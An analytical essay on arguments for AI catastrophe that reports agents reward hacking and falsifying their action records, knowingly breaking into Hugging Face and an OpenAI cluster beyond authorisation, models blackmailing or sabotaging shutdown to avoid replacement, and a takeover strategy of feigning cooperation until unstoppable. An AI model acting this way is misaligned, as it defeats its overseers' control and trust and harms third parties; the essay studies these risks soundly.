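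Hundreds of agents therefore worked on deceiving the scorer. They built easier versions of the target software, though METR never saw them succeed in replacing the original with one, and they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all apparently small trials. On 11 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, where they ran their own programs on its servers and obtained private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

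None of this could have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and in August OpenAI still described attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. An AI model classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check the results in detail. On either account,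 the agents were trying to pass a test in ways its designers did not intend.

They also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one agent reasoned, referring to Hugging Face's systems. A few agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, but of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. This bears on Müller and Cannon's question, because these agents could reflect on whether their aims were right, and sometimes did, but doing so very rarely changed their behavior.

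Reward hacking in training partly explains the incident. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, an internal research model that it never planned to release. Complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during the run, and training had reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to keep trying such methods. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

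Reward hacking does not explain why some agents gave up their remaining chance of passing to run experiments for the group. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents work in teams on a shared task. That looks like goal misgeneralisation, because cooperation was useful and permitted in training, and the agents extended it to unfamiliar agents that had different tasks and that they were not permitted to talk to.

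METR's evidence has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The team did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But companies run agents in large numbers. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten attackers among 10,000 agents.

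### Weak goals and small errors

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) doubts that unintended goals lead to disaster as readily as the standard argument assumes. Grace observes that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of systems. A machine at one extreme judges every possible action by how far it advances a single goal, so it has a use for every resource in the universe. A household robot that runs on an enormous list of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", is far from that extreme. It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do so. Grace also argues that the market may favour less single-minded systems if extreme ones keep surprising their owners, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

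The events of 2026 count against part of this. Grace guessed in 2022 that the systems of the time were closer to the reflexive kind, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents worked for days, divided up the labour and searched for unfamiliar routes to a passing score. They were still far from single-minded. METR found that they often did not clearly understand how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and many simply took up whatever work the group was doing. A system evidently does not need one consistent goal to cause serious damage. It may need one to take permanent control from people, since that would probably require keeping to a plan through many setbacks. Customers who want agents to finish long projects are paying for persistence, one of the traits behind the attack.

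Grace's other main objection is that a system's values need not match human values exactly. People's values differ, and few would call it a catastrophe if someone with slightly different values shaped the future. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a future that people would find worthless. Grace replies that leaving something out is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing a list from memory. A model trained on thousands of photographs of faces makes small errors, but it almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing a face might.

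A system that ignores something people value can do far more harm than one that weights it slightly wrong. Suppose people care equally about food, leisure and natural beauty, and a system divides a budget of 90 among them. Let the total value be the sum of the logarithms of the three amounts, so that each extra unit of a good matters less than the last. The best division is 30 each. A system that weights food 10% too high and beauty 10% too low chooses 33, 30 and 27, which is about as bad for people as cutting the budget by a third of one percent. A system that gives beauty no weight chooses 45, 45 and 0. The logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, so no quantity of food or leisure could make up for the loss.

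Grace is right that an argument for catastrophe has to show how large the error is, but goal misgeneralisation can produce omissions as well as small errors. The CoinRun agent had learned a rule in which the coin barely figured, rather than one that valued it slightly too little, and its training scores did not reveal this. The comparison with faces also depends on the system meeting cases like those in its training data, whereas a superhuman system would meet new ones, including some it had created. Grace allows for a further exception, a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on others.

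### Values learned from human writing

Language models may be better placed than game-playing agents to absorb human values, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of moral judgement as well as grammar and history. This argument has some merit, since a model trained on people's books is unlike a mind drawn at random from all possible minds, and its faults tend to be recognisably human. Even during the Hugging Face attack, agents rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because they considered it manipulative.

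Human writing also describes cheats, tyrants and murderers, and a model must represent them well to predict the text. Learning about values therefore doesn't determine which ones the model will act on. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a few thousand examples were enough to shift a model's behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned enough ethics to describe their actions as wrong. Training on human writing gives models an understanding of human values and some inclination to act on them, but later training can override that inclination, and reinforcement learning on difficult tasks sometimes rewards a model for ignoring it.

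Greater capability could make unintended goals more or less likely. A more capable model better understands what its developers meant, which should reduce misunderstandings. It also finds more ways to cheat, and OpenAI reports that the cheating it observes has become more complex as models have improved. People will also find it harder to score work that they cannot fully check. The experiments establish that unintended goals can arise by ordinary means in systems that companies already train, which is the whole of the second premise. They do not show how likely a superhuman system would be to have such goals, and the aims observed so far have mostly lasted no longer than the task. Developers are now setting longer tasks, and an agent rewarded for finishing a project over several months will have to keep its aims for that long.

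## From unintended goals to permanent loss of control

A system with unintended goals threatens humanity's future only if it has reasons to take power and the ability to keep it. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the reasons closely, but their results support a weaker conclusion than the usual argument requires. The ability to keep power depends on practical matters, such as who maintains the power stations and whether anyone notices an attempt to take control in time to stop it.

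### Why different goals favour the same means

In Omohundro's example, a chess robot resists being switched off because it expects to win more games if it stays on. Bostrom listed five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

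In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to that inference. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on how useful it would be, what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

An agent's other values can weigh against seeking power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Many people want a pay rise, few commit robbery to get rich, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would seek power to an extreme degree, doing enormous harm to people.

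### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to give the claim a mathematical basis, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent moving between states of the world. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows whichever course earns the most reward. They then ask which actions would be best under most reward functions.

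Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue and choose between making paperclips, playing chess and proving theorems. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Six give the highest reward to shutting down, and 18 give it to something the agent can do only by continuing. An assignment chosen at random therefore has a 75% chance of favouring continuing. If continuing offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

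Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do, on average, across a range of possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that shuts down gets one draw, worth 0.5 on average. An agent that continues can take the best of three draws, worth 0.75, so continuing gives it more power. The theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments, including ones that involve chance. They require that the options available after one choice include a copy of those available after the other, with the states relabelled. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward would then tend to avoid shutdown.

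Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it.

### What the theorem leaves open

Developers do not draw goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. To show why this matters, Thorstad gives the example of an old woman who needs help crossing the street. He would much rather help her than rob, blackmail or murder her. Shuffling his values among those four outcomes gives 24 arrangements, 18 of which favour a crime, but it is not mere luck that he obeys the law. Adding more possible crimes to the list would increase the share of arrangements that favour a crime without making him any more dangerous.

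For the agent with four outcomes, too, the reliability of training matters far more than the number of options. Suppose training succeeds 95% of the time in producing an agent that prefers to shut down when told to, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal. The chance that it prefers to continue is 5% of 75%, or 3.75%. If continuing could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would rise only to 4.95%.

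The count also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had nine final outcomes, nine of the agent's 12 outcomes would be harmless, and three in four random goals would favour going there. If such counts predicted behaviour, developers could make an agent safe by offering it Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent would more likely regard all nine outcomes as much the same as being switched off. In that case, its goals are not random across states, and the original count does not predict its behaviour either.

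Keeping options open is also different from seizing power. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent that wants to save whales seeks power by putting itself in a better position to do so. They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. Gallow shows that a preference for more options does not necessarily favour survival. He describes an agent that can take a safe option or play Russian roulette. The safe option ends the game, while surviving roulette brings the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

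Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that lead to more choices later and, in many situations, actions that preserve the agents' present desires. These actions are more likely than the alternatives, but if the difference is small, they may still be improbable. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

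*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if this is true, a robot built to rank every plan by expected chess wins would still protect its goal.

### When seeking power would pay

The original theorem covers only agents that find the best possible course of action, which real agents rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the results to agents that choose imperfectly, including some that learn from experience. The extension does not answer the objection that trained goals are not random.

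Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited claim. He treats an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. He proves that agents with random goals tend, in several senses, to favour power, but also that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will choose.

An option that gives an agent more power for one goal may give it less for another, so predicting the agent's choice requires knowing something about its goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one in six. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because the second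 would leave a one-in-six chance of that outcome. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, because it offers a half chance of that outcome instead of a third.

The ambiguity largely disappears when an agent could gain almost total control, because an agent that can bring about nearly anything can satisfy nearly any goal. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and uses many resources.

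A simple calculation identifies which agents would be dangerous. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it completely achieves its goal and 0 if it completely fails. It expects to score *v* if it cooperates with people. If it tries to take control, it has a probability *p* of succeeding and scoring 1, and otherwise scores 0. The attempt is worthwhile for the agent if *p* is greater than *v*. An agent that only has to finish a report might expect to score 0.99 by cooperating, so it would need a better than 99% chance of taking control. An agent that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips gets almost nothing by cooperating, so it might attempt a takeover even if the chance of success is small. If it also cares about people, so that harming them reduces the value of success from 1 to 1−*c*, it attempts a takeover only if *p*(1−*c*) exceeds *v*, which can't happen when *c* is 1 or more.

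Wanting some power does not imply wanting to destroy everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least some weight to foreigners' welfare. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the threat of retaliation from rivals also restrains states, and a system with near-absolute power would have no rivals able to retaliate.

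The third premise is therefore most plausible for systems with ambitious, lasting goals, weak constraints on how they pursue them and a good chance of taking control. It need not be true of every misaligned system, because a single such system with sufficient ability could cause a permanent loss of control.

### How models behave when people try to stop them

Thorstad thinks that modern language models understand morality too well to make the crude errors in older thought experiments. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to an ethical question is weak evidence of what it will do during a task, as the agents that knowingly broke into Hugging Face showed.

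In a June 2025 study called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the misbehaviour almost disappeared. In a more extreme scenario, many models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

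Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. A model solved simple mathematics problems by running commands on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program, for example by rewriting it. When also instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven of 100 runs. In a larger study of 13 models that September, the rate of interference reached 97% in some conditions, despite instructions not to interfere.

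The meaning of these results is disputed. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, noted that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both complied every time. Palisade later tried clearer instructions on more models and found that most resisted less, though some, including Grok 4, continued to resist. It also found that models resisted more often when told that they would never run again. The goal of finishing the task doesn't explain this by itself, but the models were trained on many stories about machines that fear death and may have been imitating them.

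Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were contrived. The researchers showed the model the affair and the planned replacement together and left it few other ways to protect its goal, so it may have treated the situation as a story with an obvious next step. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This difference suggests that the model was not simply playing along with a test, though its statements may not reflect what it had inferred.

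In its summary of the study, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that research of this kind relies too heavily on anecdotes and on language that assumes human-like motives. They compared it with the 1970s studies that overestimated apes' ability to learn language.

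Anthropic reports that newer Claude models have rarely or never blackmailed anyone in this test. Training has evidently changed their behaviour in this situation, though they are also better at recognising tests.

The blackmail rates do not estimate how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. But the experiments refute LeCun's claim that machines will not resist being switched off unless someone programs them to. The models had ordinary assignments, and nobody had programmed them to protect themselves. Still, none of them tried to gain lasting power. They acted to finish some sums or keep a job, and trying to control the world would require far broader goals and a much longer effort.

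### What a takeover would require

In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how AI might cause human extinction. They concluded that a system would need the aim of causing extinction, access to critical physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. A system that aimed only for control would not need the first of these, but it would still need most of the other requirements, as well as computers to run on.

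A system can copy itself only where it has enough suitable computers. If a server with eight specialised chips rents for $20 an hour and can run 50 agents at once, 10,000 agents would need 200 servers and cost about $35 million a year. A system could try to earn or steal that much, but large payments and sudden demand for chips attract attention. Copies hidden in a developer's own data centres would be cheaper to run, but the developer could shut them down once it noticed them.

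An AI system could get much of what it lacked from people. It could hire workers who did not know their employer, and deceive or blackmail officials. It could also offer an ambitious general or president a decisive advantage over rivals. It would not have to defeat all of humanity at once, since people are already divided and some would welcome a powerful ally. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers and overthrew the Aztec empire with the help of many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. The Aztecs had never encountered his weapons or diseases, whereas governments have had years to watch AI develop. Even so, his conquest shows that a small force can exploit existing divisions.

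An AI system could use cyberattacks to shut down communications or electricity and expose secrets, but this would not by itself give it control, and engineers can restore a network or run essential equipment by hand. Biological weapons could kill far more people, but making and releasing them requires materials, equipment and either human helpers or capable robots. A pandemic would also kill the people who keep the system's computers running.

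Any open attack would also alert governments, which could disconnect data centres, cut off their power or bomb them. A system would therefore do better to appear cooperative until people could no longer stop it. Every copy would have to behave well for months or years while people inspected its work and replaced older models with newer ones. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to go unnoticed, would escape notice only 35% of the time. Real steps are not independent, however, because a system that was very good at deception would be good at it in all ten. A failed step might also do the plan no harm if it looked like an ordinary fault.

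Doing without human labour is probably the hardest requirement for an AI system to meet. Chips wear out, and replacing them requires specialised factories, pure chemicals, electricity, transport and the work of many thousands of companies. Today's robots cannot run that whole system. An AI system that killed everyone now would fail as its power supply and hardware broke down, so a competent one that needed to survive would keep people alive and working. Companies are trying to build robots that can replace human labour in factories and warehouses. If they succeed throughout the supply chain, their automation will remove this protection without any AI rebellion.

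### Extinction and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and argues that each needs its own explanation. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is not evidence that nobody would survive or that the survivors could never recover.

Human extinction would be exceptionally hard to cause. An event that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 survivors, spread across different continents and climates. Vermeer and colleagues judged that even a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. An engineered pandemic might come closer, but some isolated groups would probably escape it, and an attacker would then have to find and kill them or make their surroundings uninhabitable.

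A system that had already won control and no longer needed human labour could more easily cause human extinction. It could take farmland for power plants, or let its industry change the atmosphere, without any plan to kill people. Extinction would then be a result of humans losing control, rather than the system's means of taking it. It would still not be inevitable, since a system with vast resources might spare people if it cared about them even slightly.

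Disempowerment would require less killing than extinction, but it would have to last. A system would have to prevent every serious revolt and stop people from building a rival system. People would also have to lose power over their collective future, not just control of some institutions. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several meanings of disempowerment, many of which could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

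### Whether intelligence would be enough

Clever people do not usually run the world, and many rulers have been no cleverer than their advisers. Grace argues that humans owe much of their success to cooperation and to knowledge accumulated over generations, rather than to individual intelligence. Intelligence alone also cannot solve some problems, because they depend on chaotic events that nobody can predict.

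This objection works well against a single brilliant program kept in isolation, but AI companies are building systems that start with much of humanity's written knowledge and run as thousands of copies that can exchange information quickly. These systems also have access to software and money because customers want them to do useful work. Intelligence makes it easier to acquire the resources and allies that produce power, though it does not guarantee power.

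Defenders would have AI as well. Governments and companies could use trustworthy systems to find software flaws, detect unusual spending and watch other AI systems for misconduct. They would also begin with nearly all the world's armies, factories and data centres, while a rogue system would have to steal what it needed. These are large advantages if the defending systems are trustworthy and about as capable as the attacker. But defending systems that are copies of the attacker, or share its training, may also share its unintended goals. Defenders must also give their systems enough authority to respond quickly, and a hidden adversary could exploit that authority.

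A failed attempt would also alert developers. An agent that understood this would prefer to wait, but a newer model with different goals might replace it in the meantime. That risk might lead some systems to act too early, which would make their plans less likely to succeed and might greatly benefit everyone else.

The fourth premise is much weaker for current models than for a superintelligence. The systems of 2026 can breach computer networks, but they depend on people for hardware and power, and none has shown that it can carry out a secret plan for years. A system far better than the best people at science, strategy and persuasion might find ways around these obstacles that no human planner has considered. That possibility is a good reason for concern, but it also makes the premise hard to test, because its defenders can answer any practical objection by saying that a sufficiently intelligent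 machine would overcome the obstacle.

### Losing control without a hostile agent

The gradual displacement that Cade described in 1966 could happen without any AI system seizing control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain how it could happen today. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute in all these roles, institutions will have less reason to take human interests into account.

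Taxation is the clearest example. In rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions supply roughly half of government revenue, and most of that comes from work. A government that depends on its citizens for revenue has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most revenue came from automated companies, that reason would weaken, as it has in some states that depend on oil revenue. Strikes would lose their force, and a government with automated police and soldiers would no longer need to worry about troops refusing to fire on a crowd.

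Competition would make these changes hard to refuse, since a company that insisted on human managers might lose to one that did not. The effects could also reinforce one another. Increasingly wealthy companies could lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI systems that wrote most news and entertainment could make those laws seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could rely on one part of society to correct the others.

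A serious objection is that people could keep power without working, by owning the automated companies, taxing them and voting. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, largely because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived, so dependence on citizens' labour is not the only thing that makes governments serve them. But ownership and votes matter only while the state respects them, and people who cannot strike, fight or withhold taxes would have fewer ways to make it do so.

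Another objection is that aligned AI systems would warn their users about the danger and help them resist it. A citizen with an excellent AI adviser might be better represented than any voter today. But warnings would not solve the coordination problem, because every company and country could understand where competition was leading and still be afraid to stop first, just as many governments have been afraid to be the first to cut greenhouse gas emissions. AI could help negotiate and enforce an agreement if the people with the most to gain from automation wanted one.

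The hardest step to establish is that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not make it so, because people may still be able to make decisions, replace their systems and change the arrangements. Many societies have recovered rights that earlier generations lost. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could prevent such a recovery, but they do not show how strong those pressures would be or how quickly people would respond. Their scenario also requires political institutions to fail repeatedly over years, in public view.

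Gradual delegation would also make a deliberate takeover easier. If people had already given a misaligned system control of the accounts, factories and police, it would only have to stop following orders. Without that control, it would have to steal money, recruit helpers and break into power stations, and it could fail at any of these steps.

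## How likely catastrophe is, and how much probability is needed to act

To estimate the probability of catastrophe, forecasters judge how likely each step in the argument is if the earlier steps have happened, then multiply those probabilities. The best-known such calculation gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% or 10%, while individual experts have given figures from almost zero to almost 100%. Nobody can check these numbers against past cases, so people also disagree about whether they should influence policy.

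### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would involve, and outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He divided the route to catastrophe into six stages and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier stages have happened.

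| Stage, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
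| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these figures subjective and unstable. The two lowest reflect his view that people would have chances to intervene. He expected testing to reveal many faults before release, and regulation, legal liability and public anger to deter developers from using systems they could not trust. He also thought people might still contain the problem after a disaster that caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though his paper still shows the original figures for the stages.

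At the second stage, Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that the incentive to build systems that plan would be weak, because simpler tools might do the same work. Companies now sell agents that plan, and customers pay for them. Someone who now regards the first two stages as certain and accepts the rest of his figures would get a total of 9.9%, the product of the last four stages.

Small changes to several stages have a large combined effect. Raising each 65% to 73%, the 80% to 90%, each 40% to 45% and the 95% to 97% nearly doubles the total, to 9.4%. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for every stage gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. Dividing the argument into stages shows where people disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement, and the people who reviewed his paper differed far more. Thorstad estimated the risk at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute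 put it above 77%.

### Whether more stages lower the total

If a prediction depends on six stages that each seem 90% likely, multiplying them gives a probability of only 53%, and 12 such stages give 28%. A sceptic could therefore make almost any prediction look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Correctly splitting a claim into more stages doesn't change its probability. If a forecaster splits each of six 90% stages in two, the halves must be about 95% likely on average, and the combined probability stays at 53%. It falls to 28% only if the forecaster gives every half 90%, perhaps because they are reluctant to write down a higher number.

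A larger error comes from treating related stages as independent. Suppose all six stages depend on whether alignment is hard, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is hard, each stage is 90% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. Each stage then has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those six chances gives 1.6%, but the chance that all six stages happen is about 27%, because they tend to happen together or not at all. Once one stage has happened, alignment is probably hard, so a careful forecaster would raise the probability of the next stage from 50% to 82%.

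Carlsmith recognised both errors and tried to guard against them. He reworked the argument into three stages, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, since he was already used to thinking in six stages. Using fewer stages can also cause the opposite error, because someone who judges a long chain of events all at once can forget how many things have to happen. The fallacy is therefore a reason to check how a forecaster chose the numbers, but it does not show that the true figure is higher.

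Carlsmith's total excludes misuse, and he thought he should add a percentage point or two to it for AI systems that seize power in ways that do not fit his stages.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Grace, has surveyed researchers about these risks since 2016. Its 2023 survey, the source of the automation forecasts discussed earlier, had a response rate of 15%, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The team randomly assigned participants different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

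| What might cause it | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The answers are also inconsistent. People asked about loss of control gave higher figures than people asked about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways those advances could lead to this outcome. Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine.

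Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower after the graduates saw the odds of other rare events. They also note that expertise in AI doesn't make someone a skilled forecaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objection to framing a question around extinction. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust its methods are. Each respondent in 2023 answered two of four differently worded questions about extremely bad outcomes, and the median answer to each question was 5% or 10%. That is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.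 Most of the same researchers (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from 10% and analysed 1,580 of those replies. On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

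In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. The spread is certainly too wide for anyone to call 10% the expert view.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%. It was probably this high in large part because worried people were more likely to attend.

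Some headline figures are high because they concern much smaller disasters than human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, counting a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimate is a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, would meet either damage threshold.

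### Individual estimates

Several researchers gave their own estimates of the risk after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated a 70% chance within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

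*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Hindustan Times reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, expects human extinction within a few years unless governments act. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

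These estimates are opinions, and they often answer different questions. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave about a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, but nearly 50% that humanity would somehow have irreversibly ruined its future by then. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

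Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. If Williams thought that regulation had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his unconditional estimate would be 40%. A low forecast is not necessarily an argument against regulation, because some optimists may be assuming that governments will step in, as a reader of Hanania's post pointed out.

### Why informed people disagree

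In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring the two sides together. It recruited 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

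Participants spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments, but neither group changed its views much. They then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Much of the disagreement was about how soon severe harm might come. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

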